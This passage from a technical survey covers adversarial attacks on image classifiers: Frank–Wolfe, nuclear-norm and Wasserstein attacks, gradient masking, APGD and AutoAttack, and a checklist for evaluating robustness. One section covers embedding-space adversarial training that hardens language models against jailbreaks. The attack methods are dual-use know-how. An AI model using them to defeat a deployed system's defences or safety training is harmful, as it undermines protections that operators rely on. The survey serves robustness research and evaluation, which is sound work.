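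Their other experiment is more informative because the success rates differ. The attacker sees only the network's output scores and estimates the gradient from how those scores change under small random perturbations. On ImageNet, with at most 50,000 queries per image, the better Frank–Wolfe variant succeeded on 98.4% of images and averaged about 15,100 queries, while PGD with estimated gradients succeeded on 88.0% and averaged about 26,300.

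Chen and colleagues also prove that, for smooth losses, the attack approaches a point where no direction within the set raises the linearised loss, with an error that falls like 1/√T over T steps. This point may not be the worst perturbation in the set.

### Perturbations with a small nuclear norm

*Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021) treats the perturbation as a matrix of pixels and limits its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Linear maximisation over the resulting set requires much less computation than projection onto it.

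Any matrix G is a sum of simple matrices σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, where u_k and v_k are vectors of length 1 and the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … are never negative. The nuclear norm adds up singular values as the l1 norm adds up absolute changes, and the solution is similar too. If G is the gradient, the best perturbation of radius ρ puts the whole allowance into the leading pair of vectors:

δ = ρ u_1 v_1ᵀ, which gains ρσ_1.

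For a 2×2-pixel image whose gradient has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the singular values are 3 and 1. With ρ = 1, the best perturbation raises all four pixels by 0.5 and gains 3, whereas the best l1 step of size 1 changes one pixel and gains 2.

In the matrix u_1v_1ᵀ, all rows are multiples of one row, so the perturbation forms a regular pattern. A Frank–Wolfe attack adds at most one such pattern per step. Each step needs only the leading pair of vectors, which a standard iterative algorithm finds quickly, while a projection needs the full decomposition. Kazemi and colleagues describe the attack's visible effect at larger radii as blurring.

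To confine the blur to part of the picture, they divide the pixels into groups and add up the groups' nuclear norms. The best perturbation then changes only one group. Their printed formula uses the group whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm, but it should use the one whose gradient has the largest leading singular value. If one group's gradient has singular values 2 and 2 and another's has 3 and 0, the formula selects the first group and gains 2ρ, while the second would gain 3ρ.

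They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been through adversarial training for l∞ and had 81.25% accuracy on clean images:

| Attack | Accuracy | Average l2 length |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l∞ radius 8/255 | 49.95% | 1.68 |
| Nuclear norm, radius 1 | 44.28% | 1.38 |
| Nuclear norm, radius 3 | 3.06% | 3.37 |

The fall to 3% came from perturbations twice as long as PGD's in l2. The attack at radius 1 is stronger evidence, because it did more damage than PGD with a shorter perturbation. However, the network was trained against l∞ perturbations, and the comparison doesn't include an l2 attack of the same length. The damage may come from leaving the l∞ ball rather than from the low-rank pattern.

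The nuclear radii also need careful interpretation. A matrix's nuclear norm is never smaller than its l2 norm, yet Kazemi and colleagues report an average nuclear norm of 0.91 for perturbations whose average l2 norm is 1.38. This would make sense if they computed the nuclear norm for each colour channel separately, since three equal channels with a combined l2 norm of 1.38 would each have an l2 norm of 1.38/√3, or about 0.80.

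### Moving brightness around the picture

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, limited the cost of moving brightness from pixel to pixel. They scale the image so that its brightness adds up to 1. A transport plan Π specifies how much brightness Π_ij moves from pixel i to pixel j, at a cost of C_ij per unit, where C_ij is the distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the lowest total cost of any plan that turns one into the other:

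minimise the sum of all C_ijΠ_ij, with Π_ij ≥ 0.

A Wasserstein radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two. Shifting a whole drawing sideways by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, even though some pixels may go from black to white. Slightly greying the whole picture is a small change in l∞ but can be a large one in Wasserstein distance, because brightness has to move from the bright areas to the dark ones. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that for common real-world changes to images, the Wasserstein distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change, while the l2 distance does not.

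Projection is hard because even measuring the distance means solving a linear program with n² unknowns, or about 23 billion for a 224 by 224 colour image. Wong and colleagues reduced the work by letting brightness move only within a 5 by 5 window, which leaves 25 destinations per pixel. They also added an entropy term that favours spreading brightness over many destinations. The algorithm then rescales the rows of the transport plan, rescales its columns, and adjusts the weight on transport distance, repeating these steps until they converge. This is a variant of the Sinkhorn iteration, a standard way to approximate Wasserstein distances. The result always lies inside the ball, but it isn't the nearest point.

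With this approximation, PGD reduced a normal CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% accuracy to 3% at radius 0.1. A network trained against the attack kept 76% accuracy. A smaller network with guaranteed l∞ robustness fell only from 66% to 61%.

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) showed in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* that the approximation had severely weakened the attack. They took a point at distance 0.797 and projected it onto a ball of radius 0.5. The exact projection lies at distance 0.5, but the approximate projection returned points at distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the strength of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the point was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the approximation moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555. In a PGD attack, every projection therefore pulls the image back towards the original, and small steps make almost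 no progress.

### Putting a price on transport

Wu and colleagues replaced the approximate projection with an exact one and also built a Frank–Wolfe attack. Both methods replace the limit on cost with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. With λ fixed, each pixel's brightness can be handled separately. The attacker then uses bisection to find the λ that makes the total cost equal the radius, and about 15 steps are enough.

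In the linear problem, each pixel i sends its brightness to the pixel j with the largest g_j − λC_ij. Suppose three pixels in a row have brightness (0.5, 0.5, 0) and gradient (0, 1, 3), and the radius is 0.1. Moving brightness from the middle pixel to the right-hand one gains 2 per unit of transport cost, the highest rate available, so the best attack moves 0.1 and gains 0.2.

However, λ alone doesn't determine this answer. No brightness leaves the middle pixel if λ is slightly above 2, but all 0.5 leaves if λ is slightly below 2, which uses five times the allowance. At exactly 2, moving and staying are equally good, and the rule doesn't determine how much to move. Wu and colleagues solve this by adding a very small entropy term, which divides each pixel's brightness among destinations in proportion to exp((g_j − λC_ij)/τ) for a small constant τ. The amount moved then changes smoothly with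 λ.

The box constraint causes a further difficulty because clipping pixels brighter than 1 reduces the image's total brightness, and the Wasserstein distance is defined only between images with the same total. Wu and colleagues therefore finish with a slower projection that enforces both the box and Wasserstein constraints. This correction matters most on MNIST, where many pixels are already white. At radius 0.1, accuracy under the exact attack was 42.6% without the correction and 63.4% with it.

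The next table gives accuracy under each attack, with the strongest setting that ran for the approximate method:

| Data and radius | PGD, approximate projection | PGD, exact projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet (100 images), 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The older attack did worse even though its images were allowed to exceed the valid pixel range. On CIFAR-10, the new attacks are about as effective at radius 0.005 as the attack Wong and colleagues reported at 0.1. Exact PGD is slightly stronger than Frank–Wolfe, but each iteration of its search for the Lagrange multiplier takes two to three times as long.

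These results cast doubt on the 76% for the adversarially trained network. When Wu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with the older attack, its accuracy was only 41.2% at radius 0.005 under their full set of attacks. Training with Frank–Wolfe raised this to 56.8%.

The better attacks also changed what the perturbations look like. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the picture, and attributed this to the Wasserstein distance. Wu and colleagues found that accurate attacks move only a few pixels, and that the shapes reappear when they strengthen the entropy term, so the pattern was probably a side effect of the approximation.

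### A penalty instead of a limit

The attacker can also do without a fixed boundary and pay for distance. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used this approach, which for squared l2 distance means

maximise L(x + δ, y) − ½γ‖δ‖₂² over all δ.

For a linear loss the answer is δ = g/γ, so images with steeper gradients move further, whereas a hard limit allows every image the same radius. Averaged over the data, the penalty corresponds to a shared budget of squared distance that the attacker can divide among the images. (Sinha and colleagues also call this a Wasserstein limit, but they mean the cost of moving whole examples in a data set, not brightness within one picture.)

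The penalised problem is easy to solve when γ is large enough. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most c times the l2 distance moved. The loss can then curve upwards by at most c in any direction, while the penalty curves downwards by γ. If γ > c, the objective is strictly concave, with a single peak that gradient ascent finds from any starting point.

In the two-variable example, c = 1. With γ = 2 and without the square constraint, the only peak is at (0.6, −0.2), where the loss is 0.68 and the penalty is 0.4. Ascent from (−0.5, 0.9) also reaches this peak, whereas PGD from the same start got stuck at a loss of 0.2. If γ ≤ 1, the objective has no maximum because moving along (1, −1) keeps increasing it.

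A solved penalty problem also gives an upper bound on the damage, while an ordinary attack gives only a lower bound. For every δ of l2 length at most ε,

L(x + δ, y) ≤ ½γε² + the highest penalised value.

In the example, the highest penalised value is 0.68 − 0.4 = 0.28, so no perturbation of length at most 1 can raise the loss above 1.28. The true maximum loss is about 1.21. The bound holds only if the attacker has found the highest penalised value, which is why concavity matters.

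A large γ limits the guarantee to small perturbations. The guarantee also requires a smooth loss. For networks with ReLU units, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They used smooth activations instead, and on MNIST the penalised problem was concave for 98% of the training images at their chosen γ. Their training method matched or beat the alternatives against imperceptible perturbations but did worse against large ones.

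### Embeddings and hidden activations in language models

A language model takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token by 1%. But the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, and a gradient step can slightly change the embedding or any later internal representation. Researchers use such steps to train models to behave safely even when their internal representations are disturbed.

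*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the embedding of every token in a prompt. Each token's perturbation is limited to its own l2 ball, with a radius between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of the model's embeddings. The attack takes ten steps to push the model towards an unsafe answer. Training then makes the safe answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely on the perturbed prompt. The update printed in the paper is a sign step, which is a poor match for an l2 limit.

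The main advantage is reduced computation. One perturbation takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for an earlier defence that searched for actual text during training. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using two training methods. Resistance to attacks made of real text improved substantially, though two of the models stayed vulnerable to one type of attack under one of the methods. Under the other method, one model withstood every attack in the main tests, but those tests used only 40 prompts, so its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

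Fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter model in the same way but without perturbations did not improve robustness, so the gains depended on the perturbations. On the same model, a single step of size ε, the counterpart of FGSM, gave similar robustness to ten steps but reduced general ability slightly more.

Larger radii made the model more robust but less useful, and at the most extreme radii it lost its general ability completely. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that refusals depended partly on a request's grammatical form rather than its content, so a high refusal rate can overstate how well a model recognises harm.

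Other researchers perturb activations deeper in the network. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) perturbs the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. The settings vary widely. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses an l2 radius of 6.0 and 16 steps, at the embeddings and three later layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2.0 and 8 steps at four layers, with the same radius for three models.

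None of these radii corresponds directly to an amount of changed text. A perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so no prompt would produce it. Swapping one word for another can also move the embedding far outside the ball. If two embeddings have average length and are roughly perpendicular, the distance between them is about √2 times that length, or 14 to 28 times the radius in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments.

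The scale of a layer's outputs is also partly arbitrary. Doubling the outputs and halving the weights applied to them leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but halves the relative size of a perturbation of radius 2.0. Dividing the radius by the average embedding length corrects for this problem, which remains when three models share one absolute radius.

The case for this defence therefore rests on tests with real text. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical link by showing that, in a simplified model, training with a larger embedding radius lowers an upper bound on the error under attacks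 on the input itself. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which should be neither too large nor too small, so the paper proposes a training penalty on their variance.

Another response is to include real text in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, MixAT, which adds some text attacks to the embedding perturbations and has a similar running time.

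## Checking whether an attack has found the worst case

A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists. When an attack fails, either the network resists every perturbation in the set or the attack missed one that fools it, and the robust accuracy alone doesn't show which. An evaluator therefore needs separate evidence that the attack came close to the worst case.

### The conjecture that PGD is enough

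Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not find significantly higher maxima than PGD does, so they called PGD a "universal" first-order attack. If they are right, an evaluator who has run PGD properly has little to gain from any other gradient attack.

Their main evidence is a search around ten images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the l∞ ball and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. But the end points were about as far from each other as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore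 seems to contain many separate peaks of nearly equal height.

Another run of the same attack on these ten images would almost certainly find no higher peak, but one may still exist. If a random start had a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching it, 100,000 starts would have found it with about 95% probability, but in hundreds of dimensions a peak can easily be harder to reach. Suppose PGD finds the highest peak only when 20 particular pixels all start on the correct side of their original values. That happens about once in a million random starts, so 100,000 starts would miss the peak 91% of the time. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist, and claim only that first-order methods have trouble finding them.

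Similar losses can also come from a flaw that all the runs share. For example, 100,000 restarts of the mismatched attack that takes sign steps in an l2 ball would all have reached the same loss, which was below the true maximum.

### A network that looked robust in l2

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network on l∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, but they also attacked it with PGD in l2. It kept quite good accuracy even at an l2 radius of 4.5, where the perturbations are large enough to confuse a person. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the same network at a radius of only 1.5:

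| Attack, l2 radius 1.5 | Uses gradients | Accuracy, undefended network | Accuracy, Mądry's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One l2 step | Yes | 48% | 96% |
| Repeated l2 steps | Yes | 13% | 88% |
| DeepFool | Yes | 18% | 91% |
| Boundary Attack | No | 21% | 37% |
| Pointwise Attack | No | 91% | 71% |
| Worst case over all l2 attacks | – | 8% | 35% |

The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. On the undefended network it did slightly worse than repeated gradient steps, as expected of an attack with less information. On Mądry's network it did far better, with a median perturbation of length 1.4, whereas the PGD results had implied a median above 5. The median over all the attacks on the undefended network was 1.1,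 so the l∞ training had given very little protection in l2.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the network's first layer, where training had produced filters that output zero until a pixel is brighter than about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an l∞ attacker with a limit of 0.3 can't switch these filters on, and the protection in l∞ is real. An l2 attacker can switch them on, since a radius of 1.5 is enough to brighten nine black pixels by 0.5 each. But below the threshold the slope is exactly zero, so an attacker can't tell from the gradient that brightening those pixels would help. The loss looks like a staircase, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps.

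Schott and colleagues also estimated gradients numerically from small changes to the input. Repeated steps along these estimates still left accuracy at 88%, which makes sense if the surface is flat and backpropagation is working correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, too, the l∞-trained network was the only standard network that resisted gradient attacks but did poorly against attacks that use just the label.

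### Gradient masking and its signs

This is an example of gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits the designers had chosen.

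When masking follows from the design of a defence, they call it obfuscated gradients. They describe three causes and a remedy for each:

- Shattered gradients come from operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose a score equals 3 times a pixel's value rounded to the nearest 0.1. The slope is zero almost everywhere, yet raising the pixel from 0.52 to 0.56 raises the score from 1.5 to 1.8. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the score, but treats it as the identity during backpropagation, which gives a slope of 3. The general method is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
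- Stochastic gradients come from defences that transform the image at random or use a random network. One gradient reflects one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long loops, for example when a defence "cleans" the image by repeated optimisation. The attacker writes the image as h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves alone, and differentiates with respect to z without going through the loop.

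They also list five signs of masking that an evaluator can check without knowing the cause:

1. A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.
2. An attack without access to the network's gradients beats one with access.
3. Some images survive even when the perturbation has no size limit.
4. Random sampling finds harmful perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful.

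The third sign is easy to test in l∞. A radius of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture the same grey, so a network with ten equally common classes can get at most 10% right. At a radius of 1, the attacker can substitute any picture, and accuracy should fall to zero. If accuracy under PGD is above these limits, PGD has not found the worst case.

Athalye and colleagues point out that masked gradients don't always produce these signs. They also judged that Mądry and colleagues' training method does not obfuscate gradients, and noted that the original tests had covered all five signs. That judgement concerned l∞ attacks, but the MNIST network failed in l2, which is a good reason to repeat the checks for every norm in which someone claims robustness.

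### The Frank–Wolfe gap

An attacker can also measure whether the attack has converged. Compute the gradient g at the attacked input x + δ, then find how much further the linearised loss could rise within the ball. For l∞ the answer is

gap = max over δ′ in the ball of g·(δ′ − δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − g·δ.

This is the Frank–Wolfe gap, which *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses to measure the quality of an attack. Coordinate i contributes ε|g_i| − g_iδ_i, which is never negative. It is zero only if the slope g_i is zero or the pixel has moved by the full ε in the direction of its slope. For another norm, ε‖g‖_q replaces ε‖g‖₁.

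The formula ignores the box constraint, which matters on MNIST. If darkening a black pixel would increase the loss, the pixel still keeps the gap above zero even though it can't get any darker. Pixel i should contribute |g_i| times the distance it can still move in the direction that increases the loss.

Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD and sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by gap. Groups with smaller gaps had lower accuracy and higher loss. They also tracked 20 individual images through the attack. The gaps all fell towards zero, while the losses levelled off at very different values. The gap is therefore easier to interpret than the loss, because the evaluator knows in advance that it should reach zero.

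A gap of zero doesn't mean that the attack has found the worst perturbation, however. Three points in the two-variable example show the difference:

| Point | Loss | Gradient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), where FGSM ends | 0.2 | (0, −0.8) | 1.6 |
| (−0.25, 1), where PGD got stuck | 0.2 | (0, 0.45) | 0 |
| (1, −1), the true maximum | 1.8 | (2, −0.8) | 0 |

The gap shows that FGSM has failed, but we can't use it to tell the poor stopping point from the best one. It can even be zero where the loss is lowest in the ball. This happens at x when the loss compares the clean and attacked predictions.

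The gap also shrinks with the gradient, so an overconfident network can have a tiny gap everywhere. Dividing by ε‖g‖₁ corrects for this unless the gradient is exactly zero. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) uses both the gap and the cosine similarity between gradients at different steps. Low similarity means the attack keeps changing direction, which suggests a rugged loss surface.

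### A step size that adapts

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify PGD's fixed step size and usual loss as two reasons it can overestimate robustness. With their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), the user chooses only the number of steps.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball. Each update combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement, which acts as momentum. At certain checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

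- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best point found so far. It therefore searches widely at first and gradually concentrates on the most promising region. Allowing more iterations lengthens the wide search. In Croce and Hein's tests, this made the loss rise more slowly at first but end higher, while PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off early whatever the step size.

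### Losses that don't saturate

The usual loss for PGD is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct label y. If z_i is the score for class i, its input gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum of p_i∇z_i over the wrong classes.

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes. Sign steps don't depend on the gradient's size, but they fail if rounding makes it zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, every coefficient becomes exactly zero when the correct score leads the others by about 104. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant creates such a lead without changing any prediction, so a network can look robust merely because its scores are large.

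Croce and Hein tested PGD on a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. Almost every entry of the network's gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, PGD found many more errors.

The attacker can avoid the problem by using the margin loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack, the highest wrong score minus the correct score. It's positive exactly when the network is wrong, and it doesn't flatten out as confidence grows. It does still change with the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

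DLR = −(z_y − the highest wrong score) / (the highest score − the third-highest score).

For a correctly classified image with scores 10, 7 and 4, the DLR is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 leaves the DLR unchanged but reduces the cross-entropy from 0.051 to zero, within rounding.

To separate the effect of the loss from that of the step size, Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks trained for l∞ robustness. The table gives average robust accuracy, with the fixed-step version of PGD that most often gave the lowest accuracy:

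| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points, while adapting the step size lowered it by 1 to 2. On individual networks, accuracy with the margin loss was up to 21 points higher than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower. An evaluator with time for only one improvement would therefore usually gain more from changing the loss.

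Choosing a target class also helps. Croce and Hein ran the DLR attack against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. This targeted version beat five restarts of the untargeted one on 35 of 36 networks outside MNIST. On one of them, it lowered accuracy to 35.9%, compared with 48.4% for the untargeted version.

### AutoAttack and the defences it broke

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: APGD on the cross-entropy loss, targeted APGD on the DLR loss, a targeted version of FAB (which looks for the smallest harmful perturbation), and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores. The gradient attacks take 100 steps per run, and Square Attack is limited to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

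Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy came out lower than the designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. It also lowered the reported accuracy of all nine randomised defences they tested, by up to 38 points. The next table gives six of the CIFAR-10 results, at an l∞ radius of about 8/255 and with each network under its designers' names:

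| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and others, 2019 | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Mądry and others | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Zhang and Xu, 2020 | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
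| Pang and others, 2020 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao and others, 2020 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

All three gradient attacks give similar results on the first two networks, which were adversarially trained. On the next three, the cross-entropy attack missed most of the vulnerable images, though it used the same step rule as the DLR attack. The last network clearly shows the second sign of masking, because FAB failed on every image while a random search without gradients cut accuracy to about 20%.

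Even the most consistent single attack, targeted APGD on the DLR loss, was sometimes almost 12 points worse than the best attack on the same network. The cross-entropy version was as much as 89 points worse.

### What remains of the conjecture

Some of these failures come from a bad choice of step. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a toy network that withstood a version of PGD whose steps depend on the size of the gradient. FGSM and the basic iterative method ignore that size, and both fooled the network. The obvious fix for PGD is to take sign steps. Mądry and colleagues already did this, so the example isn't evidence against their attack.

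The failures under cross-entropy are more serious. They show that PGD on the cross-entropy is not the best gradient attack on every network, since a gradient attack with another loss did far better. PGD may still be close to the best gradient attack once the attacker has chosen a suitable loss.

The MNIST network's failure in l2 is compatible with even the original conjecture, because all the gradient attacks failed and the attack that succeeded used no gradients. But it contradicts the conclusion that made the conjecture useful. Mądry and colleagues had argued that training against PGD would give robustness to all current approaches, and that attackers without gradients would be weaker still. This argument also fails in l∞, though to a lesser extent. At the radius the MNIST network had trained for, Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 88.6%, while both versions of APGD reduced it only to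 90.6%. On all nine MNIST networks in the comparison, Square Attack alone also gave lower accuracy than the networks' designers had reported.

On CIFAR-10, the conjecture holds much better for adversarially trained networks. On Mądry's network, APGD on the cross-entropy came within 0.7 points of the full AutoAttack suite. AutoAttack failed to improve on the published figure for only one network, which had already been tested with a variant of PGD using 180 restarts of 200 steps. That attack left 52.81% accuracy, compared with 52.84% for AutoAttack. I would trust a large PGD attack on an adversarially trained network only after other attacks have ruled out masking.

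### Searching for the smallest perturbation

PGD fixes the radius and searches for the highest loss within it. An attacker can instead search for the nearest misclassified image and measure its distance. This second kind of attack is a useful check on PGD because the two fail in different ways.

The starting point is the linearised distance to a class boundary, which Croce and Hein's FAB and several older attacks use in some form. For a wrong class j it is

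(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖_q,

which is Huang and colleagues' ratio with scores in place of probabilities. DeepFool, an attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard from the same period, computes this distance for every wrong class, moves to the nearest boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

The nearest class depends on the norm. Suppose class A trails the correct class by 2 with a gradient difference of (4, 0), and class B trails by 2.4 with a gradient difference of (3, 3):

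| Norm of the perturbation | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2.4/6 = 0.4 |
| l2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2.4/4.24 = 0.57 |
| l1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2.4/3 = 0.8 |

An l∞ attacker should aim for class B, even though class A has the higher score. This is one reason to try several target classes.

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified image it reaches, which need not be the closest. Croce and Hein (2019) developed FAB, an attack for the l1, l2 and l∞ norms that keeps searching from there, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. FAB linearises the boundary at the current point, moves to that linearised boundary with a bias towards the original image, and moves back towards the original whenever the label is wrong. Over many steps, the image moves along the boundary to a point closer to the original. FMN, covered earlier with the l1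 attacks, instead takes projected gradient steps within a ball around the original image, shrinking the ball after a success and enlarging it after a failure.

Both return a distance for each image, and the share of images with a distance above ε is the robust accuracy at ε. One run therefore gives the full curve of accuracy against radius. If FAB finds a harmful perturbation of size 0.02 on an image that PGD classed as robust at 0.03, PGD missed it. If PGD succeeds on an image at a radius smaller than FAB's distance, FAB did not find the smallest perturbation. On the Wang and Zhang network, FAB alone left 29.1% accuracy and the full suite left 26.9%, so the other attacks broke images that FAB had missed, amounting to at least 2.2% of the test set.

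The curve also shows whether a conclusion depends on one radius. Schott and colleagues compared Mądry's MNIST network with a classifier of their own that rounds each pixel to black or white. At the l∞ radius of 0.3, Mądry's network was ahead, 88% to 77%. But the median distance to a misclassified image was 0.34 for Mądry's network and 0.44 for theirs, so a slightly larger radius would have reversed the ranking.

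### A procedure for evaluators

The following checks combine these results. AutoAttack does much of steps 3, 5 and 6, but its designers recommend it only as a minimum test.

1. Run PGD or APGD for 100 steps, then for several times as many. If accuracy keeps falling, the first budget was too small. Check the Frank–Wolfe gap on the surviving images.
2. Restart from at least five random points. Count an image as robust only if every run fails on it.
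3. Repeat the attack with a margin or DLR loss, and with each of the likeliest wrong classes as the target.
4. Increase the radius until accuracy reaches zero. A curve that levels off above zero means that the attack is failing.
5. Run attacks that use only scores or labels, and try images made on a different network. If they break many images that the gradient attack missed, look for the cause of the masking and repair the gradient attack.
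6. Run a smallest-perturbation attack and take the worst result for each image over all the attacks.
7. Write an attack for the particular defence, using BPDA for any step without a useful derivative and averaging over any randomness.
8. Compute a certified lower bound if the network allows it.

The last check, certification, is the only one that can show how much the attacks have missed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation in the set changes an image's label, so the certified share of images is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison, certified accuracy is 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so AutoAttack can have missed at most 64 of the 10,000 digits. Accuracy under the network designers' own attack was 96.38%. Such tight bounds are rare, since most networks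 with high accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 have no useful certificate at the usual radius.

Sample size also limits the precision of the accuracy estimate. With 1,000 test images and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Many published differences between defences are smaller than that.

### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluated networks, uses AutoAttack as its standard test for l∞ and l2. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robust accuracy. A network's best-known robust accuracy can therefore be lower than its AutoAttack score.

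In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, the best CIFAR-10 network at an l∞ radius of 8/255 had 59.5% robust accuracy, and the best at an l2 radius of 0.5 had 72.9%. By 2023 the leading l∞ result had risen to 71.07%, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a test question on Nicholas Carlini's website. That network had 93.27% clean accuracy and was trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images. These figures only go up to 2023, so anyone claiming a new record should compare it with the live leaderboard at the same norm and radius.

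## Training on one-step attacks and the choice of norm

Adversarial training attacks every image again in every epoch, so most of the computing time goes into the attack. Ordinary training takes one forward and backward pass through the network per batch of images, FGSM training takes two, and training on seven-step PGD takes eight. FGSM training is therefore about four times as fast as this PGD training, but it often produces a network with no robustness.

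### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found early on that their ImageNet network classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, because the perturbation contained information about the correct label. They called this label leaking, and it makes high accuracy under FGSM poor evidence of robustness.

In logistic regression the FGSM perturbation is −εy sign(w), which reveals y. But a linear model can't exploit this. It would have to raise its score for the class +1 when the pattern −sign(w) appears, which requires reversing its weights, and that would reverse the FGSM pattern too. A deep network isn't constrained in this way, because its gradient at x doesn't determine its output at a distance ε from x.

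Kurakin and colleagues recommended computing the attack without the true label. This keeps the perturbation from revealing the label to the model, but it doesn't make a single step any better at finding the worst perturbation.

### Catastrophic overfitting

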